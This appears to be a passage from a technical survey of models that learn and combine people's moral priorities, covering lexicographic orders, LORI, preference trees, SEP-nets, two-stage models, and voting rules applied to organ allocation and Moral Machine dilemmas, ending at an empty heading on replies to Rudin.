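Cycles are rare in small groups. If ages are spread evenly from 5 to 72, survival gains are spread evenly from 1 to 50 points, and the two are unrelated, about one in 110 random groups of three forms a cycle under this rule. But a waiting list of 100 people contains 161,700 groups of three, so it would have more than 1,400 cycles on average.

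Whether allowing cycles counts against the model depends on its purpose. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people choose in cycles between carefully designed gambles, so a model that allows cycles may describe these people better than one that doesn't. But a hospital that has to rank its patients needs a rule that doesn't produce cycles.

Strict priority also still applies above the threshold. Once the age gap exceeds ten years, no survival gain can make up for it, so the model ranks a 20-year-old who would gain 1 point above a 31-year-old who would gain 50.

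Fitting a semiorder is simple if the thresholds are known. The researcher records every difference below the threshold as a tie, then uses any method for fitting plain orders. If the thresholds are unknown, a computer can try several. But trying ten thresholds for age and ten for survival gain would increase the number of possible models in the life jacket survey from 645,120 to 64.5 million. The best-fitting model would then match more of a participant's mistakes, because there would still be only 30 answers to fit.

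### LORI: learning the thresholds

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) presents LORI, a method that learns the thresholds together with the priorities. LORI gives each option several scores, called rewards, and compares them in order of priority. Each score can combine several features, so lesser reasons can add up within a score. The method also allows for errors.

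For each score, the probability that one option is significantly better than another is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(d − ε))),

where d is the first option's lead, ε is the threshold and α measures how consistently the person applies it. When the lead equals the threshold, the probability is 50%. Replacing d with −d gives the probability that the option is significantly worse. The remaining probability is that of a tie, in which case the next score decides.

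For Gita and Hugo, let the first score be youth in decades, with a threshold of 1, and the second be survival gain in tens of points, with a threshold of 0.5. Let α be 3 for both.

1. Gita leads by 0.8 decades. She wins on youth with a probability of 35%, Hugo wins with less than 1%, and they tie with 64%.
2. If they tie, Hugo's ten-point lead on survival gain is significant with a probability of 82%.
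3. Overall, Hugo wins with a probability of 53% and Gita with 36%. The other 11% is undecided, and a coin flip would raise Hugo's total to 58%.

By the same calculation, Ines beats Hugo 58% of the time and Gita beats Ines 86% of the time, so the cycle remains as a tendency. Hüyük and colleagues give a similar example and prove that no model with a single score can reproduce such a cycle.

LORI learns by gradient descent, repeatedly making small changes to the weights and thresholds that make the observed choices more probable. In this way it learns both the combinations of features and their order, while methods for plain orders can only arrange features that the researcher has already defined.

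Hüyük and colleagues first tested LORI on a simulated expert who compared courses of chemotherapy. The expert's first priority was to keep the patient's average white blood cell count at or above a safe level, and the second was to shrink the tumour. After learning from 1,000 comparisons, LORI correctly predicted 92.4% of new ones, against 89.1% for a comparable method that used a single score. The test favoured LORI because the expert's preferences were simulated with the same kind of model that LORI learns. When the simulated preferences came from a single score, LORI still did best, but its lead was smaller.

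### Need and benefit in liver transplants

Hüyük and colleagues then applied LORI to American liver transplants. Their data covered 3,942 livers and 4,070 patients on the waiting list in 2019, and gave about 2.45 million comparisons between a patient who received a liver and one who didn't. They described each patient by need (how soon the patient would be expected to die without a transplant) and benefit (how many days of life the liver would add).

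The single-score method learned a constant exchange rate of about 1.6 days of benefit for each day of need. LORI learned two scores, the first based almost entirely on need and the second almost entirely on benefit. Each day of need added 0.0139 to the first score, whose threshold was 0.8944, so a gap in need became significant at about 64 days. For smaller gaps, enough extra benefit could still outweigh greater need.

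The researchers conclude that no benefit can outweigh a need gap of more than 65 days, which guarantees the liver to the needier patient. "Guarantees" is too strong, because the model allows for error. By the published formula, if the other patient would benefit far more, the needier patient is preferred only about 60% of the time at a gap of 100 days, and 95% of the time at about nine months. The fitted model therefore gives need a much less strict priority than the order "need, then benefit" implies.

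Hüyük and colleagues note that the order also has an institutional explanation. The American system offered livers according to a score that measures how sick patients are. Doctors could then decline an offer and wait for a more beneficial one, so the procedure considered need before benefit. The learned priority is therefore a good summary of who received livers, but it doesn't show that any doctor or patient thought need should come first.

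### Preference trees

Lexicographic preference trees allow exceptions. Booth and colleagues illustrate this with a customer who prefers any laptop to any desktop. If both are laptops, she looks next at colour and prefers yellow to black, because she doesn't want to be seen with a dull laptop in a meeting. If both are desktops, she looks at the disc drive before colour, and prefers black to yellow.

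The American kidney rule, which uses longevity only for the best fifth of kidneys, has the same structure. Kidney quality goes at the top of the tree. Both patients are candidates for the same kidney, so they tie on its quality, and quality only determines which branch applies. Longevity ranks high on the branch for the best kidneys. On the other branch, longevity comes last, or the tree omits it if the model allows incomplete branches.

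A tree can also handle the medic who treats the moderately wounded first, if it can rank a feature's values in any order. Unlike a semiorder, a tree always produces a consistent ranking.

In a lexicographic preference tree, a condition can affect a comparison only if both options meet it. Suppose someone puts young patients first but thinks that dependents matter only among the young. A tree with age at the top can represent this. It can't represent someone who thinks that an old patient with three dependents should sometimes be chosen over a young patient with none, because the tree compares age first and the two patients differ on it. Each branch is still a strict priority order, so a large advantage on a lower-priority feature, or several smaller advantages together, can't outweigh a difference on a higher-priority one.

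### How much data a tree needs

Booth and colleagues distinguish six classes of tree. The directions can be known in advance, unknown but the same on every branch, or dependent on earlier features. The priority order can be the same on every branch or depend on earlier features. The table applies their formulas to seven yes-or-no features. It shows how many well-chosen questions it takes, in the worst case, to identify the tree of a person who never makes a mistake.

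| | Directions known | Directions unknown but fixed | Directions conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| One priority order | 14 | 21 | 141 |
| Conditional priority order | 101 | 108 | 228 |

The numbers grow quickly because the tree can split in two at every feature. A full tree over n features has 2ⁿ − 1 places (127 for seven features) where a feature can decide a comparison, and each may need its own direction.

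The amount of data needed to learn from given answers grows in the same way. The VC dimension, which reflects how freely a model can fit any pattern of answers, is n for plain orders and 2ⁿ − 1 for trees with conditional directions. With seven features, it rises from 7 to 127, so according to learning theory, the trees need about eighteen times as many answers to reach the same accuracy.

No model that always ranks consistently can have a higher VC dimension than such a tree. Seven yes-or-no features distinguish 128 kinds of people, and any 128 different comparisons among them must include a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. A consistent ranking cannot place A above B, B above C and C above A, so it cannot match every possible set of answers. Trees with conditional directions are therefore as flexible, by this measure, as a consistent model can be, and a good fit to one participant's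 30 answers would be very weak evidence that the participant thinks in this way.

Booth and colleagues don't consider the task hopeless, because ordinary decision trees have a VC dimension of similar size and often work well in practice. A researcher can also limit the exceptions. If only one feature, chosen in advance, creates branches, the model consists of that feature and two plain orders of the other six. Its VC dimension is 1 + 6 + 6 = 13, much closer to 7 than to 127. The kidney rule needs only one such branching.

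### A tree learner that tolerates errors

Booth and colleagues' greedy method works for trees as it does for plain orders, except that it also splits the undecided comparisons between the branches. For five of the six classes, it finds a perfectly fitting tree if one exists. It still fails if the answers contain a contradiction.

Bräuning and Hüllermeier's *Learning Conditional Lexicographic Preference Trees* presents a version that accepts errors. At each step, it chooses the feature that gets the highest share of its comparisons right. It can also put two features in one step and rank their combinations. For example, a step that combines three age bands with whether someone has dependents ranks six kinds of people, so it can put a middle-aged parent above a child, and a child above an old parent. This allows trade-offs between the two features, but each added feature multiplies the number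 of combinations to rank.

Bräuning and Hüllermeier tested the program on standard datasets on subjects such as wine, credit applications and medical tests. They turned each dataset into comparisons, such as one between a good wine and a bad one. On ten of the datasets, they could compare the program with LexRank, an existing program that learns plain priority orders. They measured the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

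| Method | Average over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.87 |
| Tree learner | 0.84 |
| Decision tree | 0.79 |
| Plain priority order (LexRank) | 0.76 |

On six of the ten datasets, the tree learner and LexRank scored within 0.02 of each other. The difference in their averages comes from the other four, where LexRank did badly and scored little better than chance on two of them. So exceptions and grouped features helped a great deal in some domains and hardly at all in others. The test doesn't show which of the two extensions was responsible for the improvement.

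Naive Bayes, which has no priorities, did best on average. It gives each feature value points based on how common that value is among the good and bad cases, then adds up the points. None of these datasets records moral choices, so they don't show which model suits a dilemma, but the results suggest that a more flexible priority model may still do worse than a simple sum.

### Hierarchical models

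Hierarchical models also group features. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (George and Ozaki, 2025) applies them to Moral Machine dilemmas. A hierarchical model compares options level by level, but a level can contain several features, whose values the model adds together. The same feature can appear on more than one level.

In one example, a person ignores dogs and first compares the total number of humans in each group, counting adults and children together. If the totals are equal, the person compares the number of children. This person would save one adult and four children rather than two adults and three children, because both groups contain five humans but the first has more children.

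A plain order that puts children first would give the same answer, but it can't match all the choices of someone who counts humans first. That person saves three adults rather than two children, and three children rather than two adults. The first choice rules out putting children first and the second rules out putting adults first, so no priority order over the separate numbers of adults and children can match both.

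The researcher could solve this problem by adding "number of humans" as a feature, but a hierarchical model is useful when the researcher doesn't know in advance which features belong together. However, simple addition makes sense only for features with a common unit. Adults and children can be counted together, but adding years of age to percentage points of survival requires deciding how many points a year is worth. LORI learns such conversion rates from the choices, whereas the levels in this model give every unit the same weight.

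Finding the groups is hard in general. A computer can quickly check whether some plain order fits a set of statements, but George and Ozaki prove that the same check for hierarchical models is NP-complete, even with only three statements. Their proof uses the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a target.

An example uses the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11, with one feature for each. One option has the values 3, 5 and 8 on the first three features and 0 on the fourth. The other has 0 on the first three and 11 on the fourth. If a person is indifferent between these options but cares about the fourth feature, some level must include that feature. No earlier level can contain any of the other features, because it would rank the first option higher. The first level must therefore give both options the same total, so it must combine the fourth feature with others whose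 values add up to 11. Here the only solution is 3 and 8, but a long list of numbers has far too many combinations to try.

As with plain orders, the result matters little for small surveys. Seven features, for example, form only 127 groups, so a computer can try them all at every step.

### SEP-nets and cutting in line

A preference tree represents exceptions that depend on recorded features, but people can also recognise exceptions that no one has listed. A rule against vehicles in a park presumably doesn't apply to an ambulance, even if the rule never mentions ambulances. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, tried to model how people decide that a rule doesn't apply.

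Their model, the SEP-net, extends conditional preference networks, the networks of conditional statements that Loreggia and colleagues suggested for some ethical theories. It is named after the three kinds of information it separates. The scenario describes the situation, such as where a queue is and why someone wants to skip it. The evaluation estimates the consequences, such as how much worse off the people waiting would be. The preference is the final judgement, here whether skipping the queue is acceptable. The judgement can depend on the scenario directly, which represents following a rule without much thought, or through the evaluation, which represents thinking the case over.

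In the study, participants imagined queueing at a deli, for a single bathroom or at airport security. They judged up to 12 cases in which someone wanted to cut in, for example to ask the deli cashier for a new spoon. They also rated how the cut would affect the person cutting in, the first, middle and last people in the queue, and everyone overall. They answered two further questions, about what would happen if everyone did the same and how likely the situation was. The analysis included 301 people.

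Acceptance varied gradually between cases, and no simple rule explained the judgements. If people had strictly applied "no cutting in line", they would have rejected every case. If they had made an exception for anyone who didn't want the queue's main service, such as food at a deli, they would have accepted all those cases and rejected the rest. The rating about everyone doing the same was the one most closely related to the judgements, while the benefit to the person cutting in had no clear effect.

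The simpler of two SEP-nets works roughly like a vote. For each reason for cutting in, the researchers divided each type of rating into four groups, from worst to best, and recorded whether most people in each group had accepted the cut. Each of a new participant's ratings counts as a yes or no vote, depending on its group, and the model predicts the majority answer. If the vote is tied, it predicts the usual answer for that location. The second SEP-net replaces these majorities with support vector machines, a standard method for separating two classes of cases.

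| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SEP-net with majorities | 78.7% |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees, each correcting the last) | 78.7% |
| SEP-net with support vector machines | 78.3% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 76.5% |
| 100 neural networks | 71.7% |
| Single support vector machine | 71.2% |

Awad and colleagues' model clearly outperformed some standard machine learning methods but only equalled XGBoost, so their description of it as outperforming standard machine learning is only partly supported. They also ran the standard methods with default settings instead of tuning them. The more convincing result is that a procedure simple enough to carry out by hand did as well as a much more complicated one.

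The test was also easier than the ambulance problem. The model learned a separate set of majorities for each of the 25 reasons, so its training data included other people's answers about every case it had to predict. It would have no majorities to use for a new reason. It was also given each participant's ratings of the consequences, which a system acting alone would first need to estimate. A stronger test would exclude all answers about some of the reasons from training.

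### Scoring each feature before adding

Cousins and colleagues instead give up strict priority. Their two-stage models first transform each feature, a step they call editing, and then combine the results. In the versions they fitted, the first stage scores each feature value, and the second adds up the scores and compares the totals.

An ordinary weighted sum adds the same number of points for each extra dependent. A two-stage model can instead give 2 points for having any dependents, however many. If it also gives 3 points for being a child and 1 point for every ten percentage points of survival gain, a child with a gain of 10 scores 4, and a parent of three with a gain of 30 scores 5. In one version, an S-shaped curve converts this one-point lead into a 73% chance that the parent gets the jacket.

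Such a model can express all four judgements that a plain lexicographic order cannot. Large advantages can outweigh small disadvantages, and lesser reasons can add up. A middle value can have the highest score, although Cousins and colleagues ruled this out in their tests by requiring each feature's score to only rise or only fall as its value increases. They represent circumstances by letting the scores of some features depend on the value of another feature, called the context.

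However, it can't represent a semiorder. Gita and Hugo tie on age only if 20 and 28 have the same score, and Hugo and Ines tie only if 28 and 36 do. But then 20 and 36 also have the same score, so Gita can't beat Ines on age. The model edits each person's value before comparing people, so its thresholds work like age bands. This prevents cycles but means the model can only approximate people who ignore small differences, as seven of the 20 participants in the kidney interviews did.

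### The five axioms

Cousins and colleagues also derive the model from five axioms about the probability that a person chooses one option over another.

1. The order in which the options appear makes no difference. If the person chooses A over B 70% of the time, they choose B over A 30% of the time.
2. The probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C, and small changes in those two never make it jump.
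3. Every probability between 0 and 1 occurs. For any option and any such probability, there is another option against which the person chooses the first with exactly that probability.
4. The effect of changing two features at once follows from the effects of changing each one separately.
5. The fourth axiom holds except for certain context features, which may alter the effects of the others.

The first three axioms imply that each option has a single score and that the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores. With the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, the odds multiply. If a person chooses A over B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. If they also choose B over C 75% of the time, the odds of choosing A over C are 9 to 1, or 90%. Adding the fourth axiom makes each option's score the sum of separate scores for its features. If the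 fifth axiom replaces the fourth, the feature scores may depend on the context.

A strict priority order fails the third axiom because it produces only certainties and ties, never a probability such as 70%. It also fails the second, because knowing that Ana always beats Ben and Carla always beats Ben doesn't determine who wins between Ana and Carla.

This is a weak argument against priority orders. Cousins and colleagues call the third axiom a technical condition, and no survey with a finite number of possible patients can satisfy it, because finitely many pairs can't produce every probability. The axioms state the model's assumptions, but only data can show whether people meet them. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes break even the first two, and describe the axioms as an account of how a person would ideally decide.

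### Accuracy on real kidney choices

Cousins and colleagues tested the models on two sets of choices between kidney patients, one from 15 people and the other from 40. In the first set, the features were dependents, years of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day and number of crimes. In the second, they were elderly dependents, years of life gained, years of waiting, working hours after the transplant and obesity. They fitted a separate model to 70% of each person's answers, predicted the rest, and repeated this 20 times with different splits. The table gives the average accuracy of some of the models.

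| Model | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Generalised additive model | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The two-stage model was as accurate as logistic regression in the first study and one percentage point more accurate in the second, where the accuracy for individual participants typically varied by about five points around the average. Its main advantage on these data is therefore that it can show, without losing accuracy, thresholds that a weighted sum hides, such as counting dependents only as some or none. Its lead was larger on simulated decision-makers programmed to use such thresholds. Real participants may use them less, or in ways that rarely change their choices.

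Like the two-stage model, the generalised additive model learns a curve for each feature and adds up the results, but it did worse than a plain weighted sum in both studies. One likely reason is that its curves could bend in any direction and so fitted noise, while the two-stage model's scores could only rise or only fall. If so, part of the two-stage model's success came from this restriction rather than from its extra flexibility.

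The study didn't test a plain lexicographic model, so it can't show how much accuracy a priority order would lose when people answer hundreds of questions instead of 30. Decision trees, which also check one feature at a time, were among the least accurate models in both studies. But they are a poor substitute for a lexicographic model because they don't have to follow a single order of priority or compare the two patients directly.

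The framework would also allow a lexicographic second stage, which the researchers didn't fit. After the first stage has turned small or irrelevant differences into ties, the second could choose the patient who is ahead on the most important feature that still differs. Cousins and colleagues list this rule among those that people may use. Comparing it with the additive version on the same answers would show whether people who simplify the features then weigh them together or consider them one at a time in order of importance.

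## How can the priorities of many people be combined?

A hospital has one waiting list, so it can't follow a different priority order for every person it surveys. To turn many people's models into one decision, researchers can first combine the models into a single priority order or a single set of weights, then apply the result to every case. Noothigattu and colleagues combined models from the Moral Machine data by averaging the visitors' weights. Researchers can also keep the models separate and use each one to cast a vote on every case, which computer scientists call virtual democracy.

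### A cycle among three voters

Majority voting can fail to produce a winner even when every voter follows a strict priority order. This can be illustrated with Dana, Eli and Finn, the same passengers who formed a cycle when one person counted features.

| | Age | Dependents | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10 | 0 | small problems |
| Eli | 30 | 4 | moderate problems |
| Finn | 50 | 2 | great |

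Suppose three voters agree that youth, dependents and good health count in a passenger's favour, but each puts a different feature first. The age-first voter ranks the passengers Dana, Eli, Finn. The dependents-first voter ranks them Eli, Finn, Dana, and the health-first voter ranks them Finn, Dana, Eli. Two of the three voters prefer Dana to Eli, two prefer Eli to Finn, and two prefer Finn to Dana, so whoever gets the jacket, a majority would rather give it to one of the others.

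Combining the priority orders first, by majority vote, can also produce a cycle. If three voters' full orders are age, dependents, health; dependents, health, age; and health, age, dependents, then two voters rank age above dependents, two rank dependents above health, and two rank health above age.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Lang, Mengin and Xia study when one exists in *Aggregating Conditionally Lexicographic Preferences on Multi-Issue Domains*. In their elections, every combination of yes-or-no features is an option, as when a committee settles several questions at once. If an odd number of voters share one priority order, there is always a Condorcet winner, even if they disagree about whether yes or no is better on each feature. The committee can find it by voting on one feature at a time, in that order.

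The same reasoning works for passengers. If all voters share an order of features, they all decide between two passengers on the first feature where the two differ, and the passenger the majority prefers on that feature wins. The majority therefore ranks passengers as a single lexicographic person would, so its preferences can't form a cycle. Lang and colleagues show that without a shared order, three voters and two features are enough to leave no Condorcet winner.

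### Points for positions

Other voting rules use points. Plurality gives one point to each voter's first choice. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it, so each voter gives three passengers 2, 1 and 0 points. In the example above, all three passengers tie under both rules.

When every combination of features is an option, 20 yes-or-no features make more than a million options, too many to rank one by one. Lang and colleagues avoid ranking them by calculating Borda points from the features. With three features, a lexicographic voter gives an option 4 points if it has the value the voter prefers on their top feature, plus 2 for the second and 1 for the third. A computer can therefore add up the voters' points for each feature separately, without listing the options.

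Suppose two voters rank age first, then dependents, then health, and a third ranks dependents first, then health, then age. Being a child gets 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 points, having dependents gets 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and being in great health gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Ana, the child from the first example, scores 9. Ben, who has dependents, scores 8, and Carla, who has dependents and is in great health, scores 8 + 4 = 12. Carla gets the jacket, although two of the three voters would have saved Ana.

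Each voter is noncompensatory, but the group's total is a compensatory weighted sum. If a researcher instead used the totals only to rank the features, the order would be age, dependents, health, and Ana would get the jacket. In this example, the choice of procedure affects the outcome as much as the voters' views do.

The Borda count is easy to compute for plain priority orders, even if voters have different orders and directions. But Lang and colleagues prove that finding the winner is NP-hard when the direction for one feature can depend on other features, as it can in preference trees.

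A small change to a voting rule can also make the winner hard to find. If voters approve the top half of all options, each only has to name one feature and its preferred value, and counting is easy. If they approve the top quarter, two features matter, and finding the winner is NP-hard. Lang and colleagues translate many of the hard cases into a standard logic problem for which good programs exist. This difficulty could be a problem for a committee voting on a policy with dozens of interacting clauses, but not when three passengers need one jacket.

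### Group predictions in the life jacket survey

Mohsin and colleagues tested whether models of individuals can predict what a group would decide. The survey had 29 shared scenarios. In each of 28, about 25 participants ranked the same three passengers. In the other, all 673 participants ranked the four *Titanic* passengers. The researchers fitted each person's model to that person's other answers and used it to predict their rankings in the shared scenarios. They then applied a voting rule to the predicted rankings and to the real ones, and counted a prediction as correct if both produced the same winner.

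| Model | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order (Lex Learning) | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Decision tree | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Each of the 29 scenarios is worth 3.4 percentage points, so the scores of 0.59 and 0.62 under Borda differ by one scenario, 17 correct versus 18. Guessing would get about 10 right, give or take two or three.

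Only the priority orders clearly beat guessing under both rules. That is mildly encouraging, but the other rows show that these figures are unstable. Logistic regression and the neural networks had almost the same accuracy on individual answers, yet logistic regression did well under plurality and badly under Borda, while the neural networks did the reverse. Nothing obvious about the models explains this, so luck probably played a large part.

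Every model predicted the *Titanic* winner under both rules. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that individual errors cancel out in a group of 673. This is plausible if the errors don't mostly favor the same option, but one scenario isn't enough to establish it. A lopsided vote would also be easy to predict even if the errors didn't cancel out. In a group of 25, the winner may lead by only a vote or two, so a few wrong predictions can change the result. Reporting the margins would show how often this happened.

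### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

Some people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, two or more such pairs swap donors. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used survey answers to decide who should get priority when not everyone can be matched.

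In a first survey, 100 people were asked which patient characteristics an allocation policy should consider, and they most often named age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. A second group of 289 people then compared patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. These features make eight kinds of patient, and each participant judged all 28 pairs.

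The researchers pooled the answers and fitted the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. It gives each kind of patient a score p, such that the chance of choosing patient i over patient j is pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ).

| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | no | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | yes | 0.236 |
| 30 | heavy | no | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | no | 0.070 |
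| 30 | heavy | yes | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | yes | 0.024 |
| 70 | heavy | no | 0.011 |
| 70 | heavy | yes | 0.003 |

No priority order over the three features gives this ranking. If age came first, for example, the 70-year-old in fourth place would rank below all the 30-year-olds. But this doesn't show that individual participants weighed the features.

Suppose three people rank age first, then drinking, then cancer; two rank drinking first, then age, then cancer; and one ranks cancer first, then drinking, then age. With the same 4, 2 and 1 points as before, youth gets 17 points, rare drinking 16 and the absence of cancer 9. Adding up each patient's points reproduces the survey's ranking exactly. So a group of strictly lexicographic people can look compensatory when a researcher pools their answers.

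The matching algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the matchings that achieve this number, it then picks the one whose recipients have the highest total score. The system is lexicographic because the public's scores only break ties, so a high score can never outweigh an additional transplant. When it breaks ties, though, the algorithm adds scores, so one patient's high score can make up for another's low one.

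Freedman and colleagues, not the participants, imposed the top priority, because the survey did not include questions about whether, say, two patients of one kind should come before three of another.

In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62% of each kind of patient found a match without tie-breaking by score. Breaking ties by score left the overall share unchanged, but the highest-scoring patients found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. Most of the effect was on pairs with a hard-to-match combination of blood types.

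Replacing the scores with almost equal numbers in the same order changed very little, so their order mattered far more than their size. Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and advise against using these scores in a real exchange, which would need input from patients, donors and doctors.

### How averaging favours the majority

Pooled scores always break a tie the same way, even if many people would have broken it differently. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse a similar problem in the averaging method of Noothigattu and colleagues. They imagine a population of two groups, each with identical members, and ask how often the minority's preference prevails when the groups disagree.

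If two groups want exactly opposite things, averaging their weights always gives the majority its way. Suppose 70% of people give a feature a weight of +1 and 30% give it −1. The average is +0.4, and only its sign determines the outcome.

Less extreme disagreements depend on the angle θ between the groups' weight vectors, which is 0° if their weights match and 180° if they are opposite. If the minority's share of the population is α, the averaged vector lies at an angle φ from the majority's, where

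tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ).

When the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, the minority prevails in φ/θ of the disputed cases. For a 30% minority, this gives the following results.

| Angle between the groups | Cases on which the groups agree | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 83% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 17% | 12.5% |

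The more the groups disagree, the further the minority falls below its share. These figures assume honest answers. If people answer strategically, the majority can exaggerate its position enough to cancel out the minority's influence. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever there is a stable outcome, in which neither group could gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every disputed case. Strategic answering requires knowing the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average, which participants in an online survey rarely know, so the result for honest answers is more worrying for existing studies.

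Their analysis concerns weights, but a single priority order can be even harsher on a minority. Suppose 70% of people put age first and 30% put dependents first, and the combined order starts with age. Whenever a younger patient competes with an older one who has more dependents, the order favors the younger patient, so the 30% never get the outcome they prefer in these cases.

Letting the models decide each case by majority vote doesn't help either. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) point out in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* that a fixed group of 51% who always agree would then control every decision.

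### Sharing out the decisions

One option is to draw a person at random and follow that person's model. A minority of 30% then wins 30% of disputed cases on average, and nobody gains by lying about their priorities. Feffer and colleagues note that economists find this method unattractive because it leaves so much to chance and ignores everyone else's views. In their two-group setting, using the median of each weight instead of the average also removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then always wins, even when everyone answers honestly.

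*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) applied a form of random selection to the answers of the 289 participants. The method estimates how people's weights vary and draws a new set of weights for each pair that enters the exchange. It still uses these weights only to choose among matchings with the most transplants. In simulations, recipients ranked higher in the drawn preferences, on average, than they did when the algorithm used a single set of scores. But the test favoured the new method, because its algorithm had optimised for those same drawn preferences.

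Chandak and colleagues propose sharing decisions out more systematically. Their basic requirement is that a group of α% of voters who agree in every case should get its way in about α% of cases. Proportional approval voting achieves this by counting the first decision a voter approves of as 1, the second as ½, the third as ⅓, and so on, then picking the set of decisions with the highest total across all voters. If seven people oppose three on ten decisions, the seven win seven and the three win three.

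They tested such rules on the Moral Machine data by fitting one model to each of 197 countries and letting the models vote on 100 decisions. Choosing the most popular option each time gave nearly the same results as a single model trained on equal samples from every country, and the two methods picked the same option in 84% of decisions. Proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly and did better for the least satisfied quarter of countries. This benefit would be smaller in typical dilemmas, because the researchers deliberately generated options on which countries disagreed. With random options, the countries' preferences were very similar.

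Proportional approval voting requires all the cases to be known in advance, which isn't possible in a hospital. Other rules can be applied as cases arise but offer weaker guarantees, and no proportional rule can remove every incentive to lie.

A more serious objection is that fairness to the people surveyed may be unfair to patients. Two patients with identical records and identical competing patients could get different results because one case came up when it was the minority's turn to prevail. A random draw has the same drawback. Either method may be acceptable for breaking ties, where the alternative is often arbitrary anyway, but is much harder to defend as the main rule for allocating organs.

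### Middle grounds

Feffer and colleagues also recommend discussion, which can change people's views before those views are counted. George and Ozaki look for a "middle ground", a set of statements that keeps as much as possible of conflicting opinions. This could be a starting point for such a discussion.

In their example, one person would save one adult and four children rather than two adults, three children and three dogs, and another person would do the opposite. George and Ozaki weaken the first person's claim by removing the dogs from the second group and allowing a tie. The weaker claim is that saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children. It follows from the first person's claim because removing the dogs can't make the second group more attractive. The second person can accept it too, if the dogs were the reason for the original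 choice.

In general, every statement in a middle ground must follow from what at least one person said and be compatible with each individual statement anyone made. The statements must also be consistent with one another, and the set must keep as much as these conditions allow. If the original opinions don't conflict, the middle ground contains them all.

There can be more than one middle ground. Suppose one person ranks being a child above having dependents, and good health above having once donated an organ, while another person reverses both rankings. The statement "save a healthy child rather than a past donor with dependents" follows from the first person's views taken together and is compatible with each of the second person's views taken separately. The same is true of the opposite statement with the two people swapped, so one middle ground contains the first statement and another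 contains its opposite. Either middle ground sides with one person on that choice, so few people would call it a compromise.

There may also be no combination that meets the definition. George and Ozaki prove this with two people who each care about only one feature, different from the other's. If one person counts only the children saved and the other only the adults, every informative statement that follows from one view contradicts the other. The definition rules out the obvious compromise of counting both, because each person has said that the other's feature doesn't matter.

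For lexicographic models, a computer can quickly check whether a middle ground exists. With seven features, it has to test only 14 candidate statements. But George and Ozaki's method for constructing a middle ground can take exponentially longer, and the result may not settle the case at hand. In the example with the dogs, the two people could accept the weaker statement and still disagree about which of the original groups to save.

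## What does a readable model explain about a moral choice?

If a model puts age first in its priority order and assigns the life jacket to a 34-year-old over a 60-year-old, anyone can see that age decided it. Mohsin and colleagues cite this readability as a reason to use such models, following an argument by Cynthia Rudin. But that argument is about understanding how a model works, which is a separate question from how a participant reached a choice or whether the choice was right.

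### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use a readable model from the start for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, rather than try to explain a black box. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that a company keeps secret. The usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, a second, simpler model that imitates the black box's outputs.

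A post-hoc explanation can't match the black box in every case, because if it did, nobody would need the black box. If an explanation matches 90% of the time, users can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

Even a simple model that closely matches another model's predictions may rely on features the other model doesn't use. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Their model used race, and they accused COMPAS of using it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, rather than on race itself.

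Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes are necessarily more accurate than readable models, especially when the data consist of meaningful features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but in data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate. Readers can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't take into account the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

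The life jacket survey fits Rudin's argument well. Its features are all meaningful, and the neural networks barely beat the priority orders on held-back answers. However, logistic regression did almost as well as the best network, and its short list of weights is also readable. Rudin's argument is a good reason to avoid the neural network, but it doesn't favour a priority order over a weighted sum, although the priority order is easier to apply by hand.

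### Replies to Rudin

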